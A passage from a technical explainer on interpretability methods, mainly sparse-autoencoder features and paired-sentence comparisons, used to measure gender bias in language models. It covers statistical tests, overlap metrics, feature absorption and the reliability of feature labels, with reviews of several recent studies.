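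Cohen's d can also be small for a consistent effect, because it doesn't account for the pairing. For example, a feature might have activations of 1, 5 and 9 in three "he" sentences and 1.5, 5.5 and 9.5 in their "she" partners. The activation rises by 0.5 in every pair, but d is only 0.5/4 = 0.125 because the templates differ so much. Dividing by the standard deviation of the paired differences would solve this problem.

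A high d doesn't show what a feature responds to either. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used d to pick the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Depending on the combination, between 45 and 90 percent of the chosen features activated when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text that involved no reasoning.

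In the share of pairs where a feature changes in the same direction, a rise of 0.01 counts as much as a rise of 10. One remedy is to ignore very small activations. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) compares preferred and rejected chatbot responses in pairs, and records how often each feature is active in each response. A feature scores +1 if its frequency exceeds 0.01 only in the preferred response, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise.

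### How many pairs are enough?

The SAE that Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi used for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features. If none of them truly differed between the two kinds of sentence, and a researcher tested each at the usual 5 percent threshold, about 1,229 (0.05 × 24,576) would appear to differ by chance. The actual number would be lower because many features stay at zero on every test sentence and so cannot show a difference.

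The sign test is the simplest test for pairs. For each feature, one counts the pairs in which it rises and those in which it falls, leaving out pairs where it doesn't change. If the swap had no consistent effect, rises and falls would be equally likely, and the probability that all n pairs agree, in either direction, would be 2 × (½)ⁿ. For ten pairs, this is about 0.002 for a single feature. But if all 24,576 features changed in every pair, about 48 of them would move in the same direction in all ten by chance.

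The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false positive to 5 percent. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/24,576, or about 0.0000020. If all pairs agree, the probability is 0.0000038 with 19 pairs, which is too high, and 0.0000019 with 20, so a study needs at least 20 pairs for any feature to pass. A feature passes only if 20 of 20 pairs agree, at least 28 of 30, or at least 42 of 50.

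These figures assume that the pairs are independent, but twenty names in one template are closer to one observation than to twenty. Each extra setting also adds tests, so someone who looks at 12 layers with three kinds of pooling has run 884,736 tests and should correct for all of them. To reduce that number, a researcher can use one set of pairs to pick 20 candidate features and test only those on a held-back set. The threshold is then 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which ten held-back pairs meet if they all agree.

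A feature can pass a strict statistical test without representing the attribute under study. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi used sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small got 239 of 300 right. The researchers applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24,576, the next with 0.05/24,575 and so on, and 146 features passed. The top feature was labeled as being about cryptographic keys, but it was responding to "the keys", one of eight objects that John might hand over. The model had failed on 42 of the 45 sentences that contained this object, and without those 45 sentences only five features passed. The top of the ranking was also unstable, with the "keys" feature coming first in only one of five randomly generated sets of sentences.

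Resampling takes little compute and can reveal this kind of instability. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) redraws its texts 500 times, with repeats allowed, and records how often each feature stays in the top 50.

Bonferroni may be too strict for an exploratory study, which can tolerate some false positives. Such a study can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this with knockoffs, artificial copies that have the same statistical relationships as the real features but carry no extra information about the outcome. A feature passes if it predicts the outcome better than its copy by a wide enough margin. Of 512 features from the small model Pythia-70M, 129 passed at a target rate of 10 percent, so about 13 of them could be false positives.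 Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi preferred Bonferroni because they meant to interpret each passing feature by hand.

### Alternatives to a list of features

A researcher can also skip the SAE and average the differences between the model's own vectors. For n pairs, the difference-in-means vector is:

v = (1/n) Σ (h_she − h_he)

The difference-in-means vector v keeps the information that an SAE leaves in its error term, and gives one direction to test instead of thousands of candidates. Different methods can find nearly the same direction. In GPT-2 small's first layer, Tigges and colleagues found that the difference-in-means vector for sentiment had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction that a trained classifier used. However, v has no label and mixes together everything that changed consistently across the pairs.

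Putting v through the SAE fails to show what v contains. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They built a vector from 340 pairs about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. When they encoded it, the most active feature was number 4888, at 95.0. When they encoded a vector of zeros, feature 4888 was again the most active, at 89.1. Subtraction had left a vector much shorter than the ones the SAE was trained on, so the encoder's fixed offsets determined most of the result. Scaling v up doesn't help, because subtraction also removes components that every ordinary vector has and that the offsets are meant to cancel.

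The other problem is that an SAE cannot represent a decrease in a feature's activation. Among the features active on either kind of prompt, 51 percent were stronger on the prompts that v points away from, and ReLU sets such features to zero. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding both texts and then subtracting, as in the six steps above. This allows negative differences, but the result contains the reconstruction errors of both encodings. They left testing this to future work.

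Features can also be used to compare whole collections of unpaired text. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, run every document through Llama 3.3 70B and record which features activate anywhere in it. For each feature, they subtract the share of documents where it activates in one collection from the share in the other. This method can handle real text, such as the responses of two chatbots, but any difference in topic or length also affects the result. It also misses differences in how strongly a feature activates.

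The feature labels also need checking. In the earlier version of this work by Nick and Lily, a language model rewrote chatbot responses in an "organized" tone. One of the three features that increased most was labeled as relating to the Qt software framework and other technology terms beginning with Q. Another of the three concerned question-and-answer formats, so the first may just have been responding to the letter Q.

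A more recent approach is to train the autoencoder on differences from the start. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, take δ, the difference between the vectors of two paired texts, and encode and rebuild it as follows:

r = W_e(δ − b_d) + b_e

δ̂ = W_d r + b_d

The network has no ReLU, so r can contain negative numbers, and its offsets suit differences because it learned them from differences. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average sum of the absolute values in r below a fixed limit. Each pair may differ in several unknown ways, but Joshi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the method recovers each varying concept separately, up to its order and scale. The assumptions include that the model represents concepts as directions that add together, and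 that no two concepts always change together. If every pair that swaps "he" for "she" also swaps "surgeon" for "nurse", the method cannot separate gender from occupation.

The researchers tested this on Gemma 2 2B, using a score that equals 1 when the learned dimensions match the true concepts perfectly. On pairs of single words that differed in gender, the new autoencoder scored 0.90 and a standard SAE scored 0.85. When two concepts were correlated, the scores were 0.90 and 0.58. On Bias in Bios, a set of real biographies labeled by gender and occupation, the new autoencoder scored 0.82 and the standard SAE 0.74, but the new method's score varied by 0.21 between runs. A simple classifier with access to the labels scored 0.97, so when researchers already know which attribute their pairs vary, the classifier or a difference-in-means vector may be enough.

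Training on differences is more useful when nobody knows in advance how the two texts differ. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies an SAE to the differences between paired chatbot responses to find out which qualities people preferred.

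## What does overlap among the strongest features prove?

Lists of the strongest features can differ almost completely even when two texts have the same meaning, as the hobbyist who studied "specialist" features in GPT-2 small later found. So if a researcher lists the five strongest features for each sentence in the nurse pair and finds only one feature on both lists, this doesn't show that the model represents the two nurses very differently.

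### Same meaning, different features

In a follow-up from February 2026, the hobbyist asked whether specialist features respond to what a text means or to how it is written. With a language model's help, the hobbyist wrote 241 sets of matched texts on seven topics, most with three versions per set. For example, one arithmetic problem appeared as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". Social media posts appeared with slang and emoji, with slang alone and in standard English.

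The author then scored each feature much as in the first study, by how many more texts inside a category than outside it activated the feature to at least 5. A category was now one combination of topic and form, such as arithmetic in symbols. Other forms of the same topic didn't count against a feature, so one that responded to arithmetic in any notation could score well on all three forms. The author listed the five highest-scoring features for each combination. At layer 11, lists for different forms of the same topic had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.13, or about one shared feature out of five. For simple arithmetic, feature 7029 scored highest for the symbols, and feature 4163 scored highest for both versions in words.

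Most of the specialists from the author's first study also responded only weakly to new texts on their own topic, unless those texts contained distinctive symbols such as emoji or mathematical operators.

Across all 24,576 features, however, the average cosine similarity was 0.50 between two forms of the same topic and 0.14 between different topics, so the full set of activations did group texts by topic. The author suggests that GPT-2 small may have two tiers of features, with a few strong ones that detect surface markers and many weaker ones that together represent the meaning, but says this is unproven.

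The low overlap has more mundane explanations. The author chose the five features for selectivity, so they weren't necessarily the most active ones. A feature that reaches 5.1 on arithmetic in symbols and 4.9 on arithmetic in words counts for the first form but not the second. The scores are whole numbers, so several features can tie for fifth place. Some of the versions also differ in more than form. "I think the meeting went pretty well today" became "She thinks the meeting went pretty well today", which changes whose opinion it is, and the non-English comparison was between Spanish, French and German texts.

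The 0.13 and 0.50 figures are also on different scales. If two sentences each activate ten features equally strongly and share five of them, their cosine similarity is 0.5 but their Jaccard similarity is only 0.33. Showing that the top features follow form while the whole set follows meaning would require both measures for both comparisons. If the lists for arithmetic and Python code never shared a feature, even 0.13 between two forms of arithmetic would be a sign of shared meaning.

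The idea of a long tail has some support. In *A Black Box Made Less Opaque Part 1*, the finished version of the first study, the five most active features accounted for about 3 to 10 percent of a text's total activation. A top-five list therefore leaves out about 90 to 97 percent of the activation, though we can't tell from this what the rest represents.

Neither study altered any features to see what they do. The sequel was meant to check whether specialist features predict correct answers to arithmetic problems, but GPT-2 small could not do arithmetic. It continued "2+2" with "+2+2+2+2+2" and "four plus five" with "years ago".

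### Two invented pairs

In the six-feature example of the previous section, a near-tie removed one feature from the overlap. Several near-ties at once can leave almost no overlap. Suppose feature 1 has an activation of 10 in both sentences of a pair. Features 2 to 5 are at 5.1 in the first sentence and 5.0 in the second, while features 6 to 9 are at 5.0 in the first and 5.1 in the second. The top five are features 1 to 5 in one sentence and features 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9 in the other, so only feature 1 is on both lists:

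Jaccard = 1/9 ≈ 0.11

Cosine = (10² + 8 × 5.1 × 5.0) / (10² + 4 × 5.1² + 4 × 5.0²) = 304 / 304.04 ≈ 0.9999

No activation differs by more than 0.1, yet the Jaccard similarity is even lower than the hobbyist's average.

The strongest features can also overlap completely when the model's answers differ. Suppose the top five features have activations of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 in both sentences, and a sixth has an activation of 3 in the first sentence and 0 in the second. The Jaccard similarity of the top five is 1, and the cosine similarity across all six is 0.987. Now suppose the user asks a yes-or-no question. None of the top five features affects the answer, but each unit of the sixth raises the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 0.5. If the model would otherwise be undecided, its probability of answering "yes" is 50 percent for the second sentence and 82 percent for the first (a score advantage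 of 1.5 gives odds of e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1). A researcher who looked only at the overlap would conclude that the model treats the two sentences identically.

### How the cut-off affects the result

Near-ties like those in the first example are common. SAEs that keep only the k largest activations at each token have such a cut-off built in. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of this type on GPT-2 and checked which features stayed active when a text was paraphrased. In an SAE with 12,288 features that kept 128 per token, the features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94.1 percent of the time, and those farthest above it 0.6 percent.

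Rare features were the least likely to survive a paraphrase. Averaged over three SAE sizes, they survived 64.5 percent of the time when the SAE kept 32 features per token and 49.7 percent when it kept 128. Common features survived about 96 percent of the time even in the largest SAE at the highest setting. This matters for studies of bias because the features of interest may well be rare. A feature for racial slurs, for example, should be active on far fewer tokens than one for commas.

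A list of five features is also a coarse measure. Two lists can share zero to five features, so their Jaccard similarity has only six possible values: 0, 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 and 1. If a near-tie changes one feature in one of two identical lists, the similarity falls from 1 to 0.67. Averaging over many pairs gives a smoother number, but it is no more meaningful if near-ties cause most of the changes.

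The choice of k can matter more than the choice of sentences. In the first invented pair, the Jaccard similarity is 1 for the single strongest feature, 0.11 for the top five and 1 for the top nine. A researcher who tried several values and reported only one could show either complete overlap or very little, so it's best to fix k in advance or report the result for a range of values.

Which features are selected also depends on the selection rule. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used two rules to pick out the features that respond when a text is altered. For the same alteration, the two sets of features had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.698. Yet both rules gave almost the same ranking of SAE and alteration combinations by size of response, with a rank correlation of 0.986. Researchers can therefore measure the size of a response reliably without being sure which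 features are responsible.

### How the SAE affects the result

Some features are active so often that they make any two texts look alike. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10 percent of tokens. Some of them track a token's position in the sentence or paragraph, others track its part of speech, and others track how uncertain the model is about the next word. If three such features are among the top five for every text, then any two texts, even a recipe and a court ruling, have top-five sets with a Jaccard similarity of at least 3/7, or 0.43.

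Sun and colleagues found evidence that these frequent features reflect something in the model, which is a reason not to discard them as noise. They removed the directions that the features represent from the model's vectors and trained a new SAE on what was left. Almost no frequent features appeared in it, which suggests that the original ones were not a side effect of training. Some also seemed to change their meaning with the context. One pair appeared to distinguish casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. So a feature on both lists may still represent different things in the two texts.

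Larger SAEs can create differences by dividing one feature into several, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that one SAE for Gemma 2 2B had separate features for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". A smaller SAE might use a single feature for both. "London" and "lamp" would then share a feature in the smaller SAE but not in the larger one, even though the model's vector for each word is the same in both cases.

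Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues named, is harder to notice. In the SAE they examined, feature 6510 seems to mean "starts with S". It activates on most words that do, but not on "short". Feature 1085, for the word "short", has a direction that includes some of the "starts with S" direction. Training for sparsity favors this because the SAE can represent both facts by activating only the "short" feature instead of two features.

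To check this, the researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set features to zero. Zeroing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction beforehand, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. The model still used the information that "short" starts with S, but the feature that appeared to represent this information was inactive.

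The same thing could happen with a social attribute. An SAE might have a feature for women and a more specific one for female nurses. If the specific feature absorbs the general one, the feature for women would be active in "The teacher said she was tired" but inactive in "The nurse said she was tired." A researcher might then report that the model doesn't represent the nurse as a woman. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and mention bias as a case where it would matter.

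Training also adds chance, because an SAE starts from random numbers determined by a value called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that just 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to break down a model's vectors, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

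Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a more reassuring interpretation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that unstable features tend to lie in regions of the vector space that recur from one seed to the next, although each SAE divides those regions up differently.

The overlap between two sentences' features can depend on which SAE is used. Suppose the model's vectors for the sentences are arrows on a page, one pointing at 30 degrees and the other at 60. One SAE has features at 0 and 90 degrees, and each sentence activates both, so the Jaccard similarity is 1. A second SAE has features at −45, 45 and 135 degrees. The first sentence activates those at −45 and 45, and the second activates those at 45 and 135, so the similarity is 1/3, even though both SAEs reconstruct both arrows perfectly. Researchers can check for this problem by repeating the comparison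 with SAEs trained from other seeds, if any are available, or by comparing the model's vectors directly.

A feature can fail to activate on a text for no obvious reason. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a language model passages that activate a given feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. They tested an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored highly on interpretability, 82 activated on half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Human judges called 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of passages that did activate it.

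These were a small minority of the interpretable features, about 6 percent for the first group. But Tian and colleagues had already excluded 79 percent of the features they sampled because those features were too rare or did not reliably activate on shortened versions of their own examples. The excluded features might have done worse. Excluding them may also be why Tian and colleagues found almost no relationship between how rare a feature is and how reliably it activates, whereas Huang and colleagues found a strong one. The two teams also used different types of SAE.

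### What should overlap be compared with?

Jaccard similarity can only be called high or low relative to some standard, and one possible standard is chance. Two lists of k features drawn at random from a dictionary of N will share k²/N features on average. For the hobbyist's lists this is 5²/24,576, or about 0.001, so two random lists would share a feature about once in a thousand comparisons. The real lists shared about one feature per comparison, more than a thousand times as many, so an overlap of 0.13 is far above chance.

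Even unrelated texts share more features than chance would predict, because real texts don't activate features at random. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured overlap in Gemma 3 27B, using 300 sentences and SAEs with 16,384 features, of which about 10 to 20 were active at a token. With 15 active features per sentence, random lists would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.0005. English sentences and unrelated Russian ones averaged 0.13, more than 250 times as much. Karne counted the features active at the last token, which in most of these sentences was presumably a full stop, so some overlap was likely whatever the sentences were about.

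The overlap between a sentence and its paraphrase is a better standard than chance. Two sentences that differ by one word are clearly related, so they should share more features than chance would predict. A bias study has to test whether changing the attribute alters the features more than a change that shouldn't matter, such as rewording. In Karne's study, English sentences and their English paraphrases had an average overlap of 0.63, which means that rewording alone replaced three or four of every 15 active features.

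Karne's 0.63, however, can't be compared with the overlap between top-five lists from GPT-2 small, because it is an average over all 62 layers of one model and includes every active feature. Each study needs its own baseline, measured with the same model, layer, tokens and k. The hobbyist could have measured one by splitting the symbolic arithmetic texts in half and making a top-five list from each half. If those two lists had shared only one or two features, the low overlap between symbols and words would have meant very little.

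Even a well-measured paraphrase baseline can be too lenient. A paraphrase may change half the words in a sentence, while a minimal pair changes only one, so a gender pair could overlap more than a typical paraphrase and still differ in a feature that matters. Placebo pairs are a closer comparison because they also change just one word. If gender pairs overlap less than placebo pairs, the gap reflects more than the substitution of a word, though it may reflect only the gender information that grammar requires.

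### What a label does and doesn't tell us

After listing the features that differ, researchers usually look up their labels. Neuronpedia, an online directory of SAE features, lists a GPT-2 small feature labelled "references to sexism". An older label for it is "terms related to gender discrimination and bias, particularly focusing on sexism". If this feature appeared in only one sentence of a gender pair, it could look like proof that the model is sexist.

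As with the slur features in Claude 3 Sonnet, though, responding to text about sexism doesn't make a feature a source of sexism. The words this feature makes more likely include "sexist", "sexism", "stereotypes" and "Equality", which are as likely to appear in a criticism of sexism as in an example of it. The feature is active on only 0.012 percent of tokens, or about one in 8,300. It also reads the residual stream after just one of the model's 12 layers, when little context is available, so it probably responds mostly to particular words. A sentence such as "She's too emotional to run a team" contains none of those words. The model could assign higher probability to men in every job without this feature being active.

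A feature can also have conflicting labels. Different language models wrote two labels for another GPT-2 small feature on Neuronpedia, from the last layer. One is about "gender-specific words and titles", with a focus on men, and the other reads "references to gender, race, and political affiliations". If the feature were stronger in the "he" sentence, someone who saw only the first label might report that the model had recognised a man, while someone who saw only the second might suspect that it was linking gender with politics.

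A label that fits well in one setting may fail in another. Karne selected features whose labels described content and that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. These features were up to four times as likely to be inactive when the same sentence appeared in Serbian as when it was reworded in English. They were also up to 1.35 times as likely to be inactive on the Serbian sentences in Cyrillic as in Latin script, although the two versions matched letter for letter. Nothing in the labels indicated these differences, so an auditor who relied on a feature labelled as being about violence could miss violent text in Serbian.

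Labels can help predict what a feature does. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features of Gemma 2 9B by matching them with tags from online forum posts, such as "baseball". When they held a feature at a high value, the model often wrote about the topic on the label. This worked better than it did for randomly chosen features with Neuronpedia labels, and nearly as well when they chose features without first checking how they affect the model's output. But a feature that makes a model write about sexism need not make it treat women worse.

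### Choosing what to test

Comparing lists of features helps researchers choose which ones to examine more closely. A feature that appears for only one member of a pair is a candidate, especially if the same thing happens across many templates and doesn't happen in placebo pairs. In the first invented pair, eight features appear on only one list, but they are poor candidates because their activations differ by just 0.1. In the second pair, the lists are identical, so comparing them would produce no candidates. Ranking every feature by its difference between the two sentences is therefore safer, and would put the sixth feature first.

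Narrowing the features to a few candidates mainly saves computation. Setting each of the 24,576 features in a GPT-2 small SAE to zero in turn, and testing each on both sentences of 50 pairs, would take about 2.5 million runs. Testing 20 candidates the same way would take 2,000.

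## What have pairs differing in gender shown?

Gender was one of the first attributes that researchers studied with word pairs. Their original method reduces gender to a single direction.

### The gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an older kind of word embedding, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. They took pairs such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other and found the direction that the differences had most in common. They used a word's position along this gender direction to measure its association with women or men. "Nurse" lay towards the "she" end and "engineer" towards the "he" end.

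The researchers also used the direction to generate analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y", and asked ten people to judge each one. All ten called the analogy pairing "midwife" with "doctor" biased. Three said the same of "convent" with "monastery", and eight called it appropriate. The direction evidently captured both facts about gender and stereotypes.

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, looked for such a direction in four newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and Phi-3.5-mini. A word's vector in these models depends on the sentence, so they averaged each word's vectors over 6,000 Wikipedia contexts, half of which originally contained the other member of its pair. They used nine pairs. If s and h are the average vectors for the female and male words in pair j, the gender direction g is:

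d_j = s_j − h_j

g = the unit vector that makes Σ (d_j · g)² as large as possible

This is the first component of a principal component analysis. It resembles the difference-in-means vector, but because squaring removes the sign, two differences that point in opposite directions reinforce each other instead of cancelling as they would in an average.

The first component accounted for 32 to 42 percent of the variation among the nine differences, depending on the model. If the differences had been unrelated and equally long, each component would have accounted for about 11 percent. For ten pairs of random words, the first component accounted for 18 percent.

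An and colleagues then took 470 first names and trained a simple classifier to predict, from a name's position along g, whether most Americans with that name are women. It was right for 68 to 81 percent of held-out names, compared with 66 to 77 percent for a classifier that used the whole vector and 47 to 56 percent for one that used a random direction. So newer models have something like a gender direction.

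### Agreement, recognition and stereotype

A difference along the gender direction can mean that the model is following a rule of grammar, that it has registered who a sentence is about, or that it links a gender to a trait or job. Each of these needs its own kind of pair:

| What the pair tests | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Russian "он ходил" / "она ходила" ("he walked" / "she walked") | The verb's ending |
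| Recognition | "The man is nice, isn't" / "The woman is nice, isn't" | The next word, "he" or "she" |
| Stereotype | "Daniel fixed the server. Daniel's job is" / "Maria fixed the server. Maria's job is" | Nothing |

The Russian verb forms appear in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which also includes a control that keeps the same sentences but replaces the correct answers with arbitrary words. An intervention that seemed to work on those words as well would not be specific to gender.

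In English, agreement and recognition usually occur together, since choosing between "himself" and "herself" requires knowing who the person is. Recognition and stereotype are also hard to separate inside a model. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) compared prompts where a word's meaning determines the gender ("The sister is nice, isn't") with prompts where only a stereotype suggests it ("The nurse is nice, isn't"). For each type of prompt, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of connections between parts of the model) that reproduced at least 80 percent of the model's behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for inferring gender from a stereotyped word fully reproduced the model's performance at inferring gender from a pronoun.

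Some of this overlap is unavoidable because both tasks end with the model writing "female" or "male", and the parts that produce those words will belong to both circuits. Such overlap doesn't mean the model fails to distinguish being a nurse from being a woman.

Removing gender features from a classifier without losing factual knowledge is still difficult. When Veloso and Schütze set the 50 neurons that mattered most for stereotyped prompts to zero, the average probability of the stereotyped answer in Llama fell from 68 to 47 percent, but the probability of the correct answer on factual prompts also fell, from 91 to 80 percent. A benchmark with only stereotyped prompts would have shown the improvement but not the loss of factual knowledge.

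### Is male the default?

If a model treats men as the default, it should need extra information to write about a woman but not to write about a man. In the blog post *Micro-experiment*, a researcher who writes as eggsyntax looked for this asymmetry in Gemma 2 2B with the prompts "John was a young" and "Mary was a young". The most likely nouns were "man", "boy", "lad" and "child" for John, and "woman", "girl", "lady" and "mother" for Mary.

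For each prompt, eggsyntax built an attribution graph, a diagram that traces an answer back to the features that contributed to it. The features come from transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. Among features that raised the output's activation by at least 1.0, excluding the error, gender features supplied 73.8 percent of the activation for "woman" and 28.8 percent for "man".

In absolute terms, gender features added 2.4 times as much to "woman" as to "man". If both figures cover the same set of features, they also give a rough estimate of how much the other features added. Taking the total for "man" as 100, 28.8 came from gender features and 71.2 from others, such as those for "young" and for people in general. For "woman", about 69 came from gender features and about 25 from others. The rest of the prompt therefore seems to have added nearly three times as much to "man" as to "woman".

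Steering was also lopsided. Turning down the group of female features at a strength of just −0.1× changed the answer from "woman" to "man", but turning down the male features at −0.5× or −1.0× never produced a female noun. Together, these results suggested to eggsyntax that maleness is Gemma's default for humans and that active female features are needed to override it. The likely cause, in eggsyntax's view, is that the training text mentions men more often.

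This reading is plausible, but two prompts can't establish it. The percentages also depend on which features eggsyntax counted as gender features. A feature that responds mostly to men might be labeled as being about people in general and so be counted as "other". The steering result also depends on this grouping. One overlooked male feature might have been enough to keep "man" in first place. And if the female features were stronger or more numerous, the same setting would have changed the model's vectors more.

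The result may also depend on the template. "Young man" could be a more common phrase than "young woman", in which case "John was a tall" might give a different result. Even a model with no default might not write "woman" after losing its male features, since it could write "child" instead, so the switch from "woman" to "man" is better evidence for a default than the failure to switch from "man" to "woman".

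A stronger test would add the female features to the "John" prompt and compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports such a test for models that interpret images. Adding a female direction changed a male default to female, but adding a matched random vector did not.

In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) used many more sentences and separated a male default from job stereotypes. They trained a BERT model from scratch on Dutch books, then trained a classifier on the vectors of gendered words such as "koning" and "koningin" (king and queen). They used the resulting gender direction to score job titles in 5,148 sentences like "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"). A score was correct if the job title's vector fell on the same side as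 the sentence's subject. They counted a job as stereotypically female if women hold more than half of such jobs in the Netherlands.

| Subject | Form of the job title | Correct when the job fits the stereotype | Correct when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Unmarked | 93% | 40% |
| Woman | Unmarked | 60% | 9% |
| Woman | Female suffix | 97% | 83% |

With unmarked titles, women scored lower than men in both columns, as one would expect from a male default. But a male default can't explain why men scored only 40 percent in jobs that women usually hold. "De man is een verpleger" ("The man is a nurse") was more likely than not to fall on the female side, so stereotypes affected the vectors in both directions.

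The suffix made the largest difference, raising the score for a woman in a stereotypically male job from 9 to 83 percent. Part of that increase may come from the measure, because several of the female words used to train the classifier also have such suffixes. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their direction mixes word form with social gender, and they claim only a correlation. The low scores also don't prove that the model no longer represented the person as a woman. Dutch speakers use the unmarked "directeur" for directors of either gender, and the information might have been in the vector for "vrouw", which the study didn't score.

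### First names and occupations

These findings don't show whether a model's internal gender information affects how it treats people. An and colleagues studied that question with their 470 names, which ranged from almost always male to almost always female in US records.

Each name's position along the gender direction correlated with the share of people with that name who are women, at 0.65 for Llama and 0.40 for Mistral. When the models were asked directly whether each name was male or female, the probability they gave to "female" correlated more strongly with the same statistics, at 0.87 and 0.91. Asking the models was therefore a better guide to their gender assumptions than this one direction.

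Next, they mentioned an occupation, as in "Jody is a nurse. Is Jody male or female?" They compared the vectors at the two mentions of "Jody", only the second of which can reflect the occupation. In all four models, occupations dominated by women moved the name's vector towards the female end and made the answer "female" more probable, while occupations dominated by men did the opposite. The shift was largest for names common among both men and women.

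The main experiment used real biographies from Bias in Bios, with names and gendered pronouns removed. The researchers took 135 biographies of women and 135 of men for each of 28 occupations, inserted each of the 470 names into every one and asked the model for the person's occupation. That came to 3,553,200 prompts per model. For each occupation, they then calculated two numbers:

- The bias coefficient is the correlation between how female a name is in US records and how often the model identifies the occupation correctly under that name.
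- The internal coefficient is the rank correlation between the name's position along g and the probability that the model gives to the correct occupation.

The bias coefficient for pastors was −0.55 in Llama, so the model recognised them less reliably when they had a woman's name. Given one biography of someone who writes devotional books for sports fans, Llama identified the writer as a pastor under the names Luis, Logan and Jerre, but as a journalist under Alejandra, Khadijah and Margarete. (Khadijah also suggests that the person is Muslim, which would be a reason not to guess "pastor" regardless of gender.) For dietitians, the coefficient was 0.68, so the model recognised them more reliably when they had a woman's name. It labelled one dietitian a personal trainer when the name was Duc or Hunter. These correlations measure how closely accuracy followed the gender of the name, not how large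 the gap was. For pastors, Llama's accuracy ranged from roughly 70 to 85 percent across names.

Across the 28 occupations, the two coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. Some agreement was to be expected, however, because both use the model's answers to the same biographies, and a name's position along g is itself correlated with how female the name is. Individual occupations reveal more about whether the internal measure could replace a test of the answers. These are five from Llama:

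| Occupation | Bias coefficient | Internal coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Professor | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Surgeon | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| Pastor | −0.55 | −0.65 |

Someone who saw only the internal coefficients would have suspected a strong bias against women professors, which the answers don't show, and would have missed most of the bias in favour of women among nurses. An and colleagues conclude that detecting bias from internal gender representations remains difficult. They didn't test whether altering the gender direction changed the answers, so even where the coefficients agree with the answers, the study doesn't establish that the gender direction caused them.

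Text can also suggest gender through writing style, not just names. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared the two in Llama 3.2 3B, using messages written in a style associated with women or men and signed with a woman's or man's name. A classifier could identify the style from the model's vectors with 98.8 percent accuracy, but the gender of the name with only 71.7 percent. The paper suggests that names therefore contribute less than style to what the model does next.

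The design may explain much of the gap, though. The classifier averaged over all tokens. Most of them come before the name and so can't reflect it, whereas style affects words throughout the message. A fairer comparison would use only the tokens after the signature, where both kinds of information are available.

### A model trained on 37 novels

Companies rarely publish the text they train models on, which makes it hard to trace a model's associations to their source. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) avoided this problem by training a small eight-layer model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, the Brontë sisters and George Eliot. The novels contain about 7.6 million tokens.

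The researchers trained an SAE on each layer and wrote 665 short prompts, which they labelled with eleven categories: female, male, family, marriage, wealth, emotion, love, scandal, duty, class and society. A prompt could have several labels. "The girl" counted as female, and "His wife" as male, female and marriage. They kept features that were active on between 5 and 150 prompts and exceeded an activation of 5. For each feature and category, they then calculated:

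ΔP = P(active | the prompt has the label) − P(active | it doesn't)

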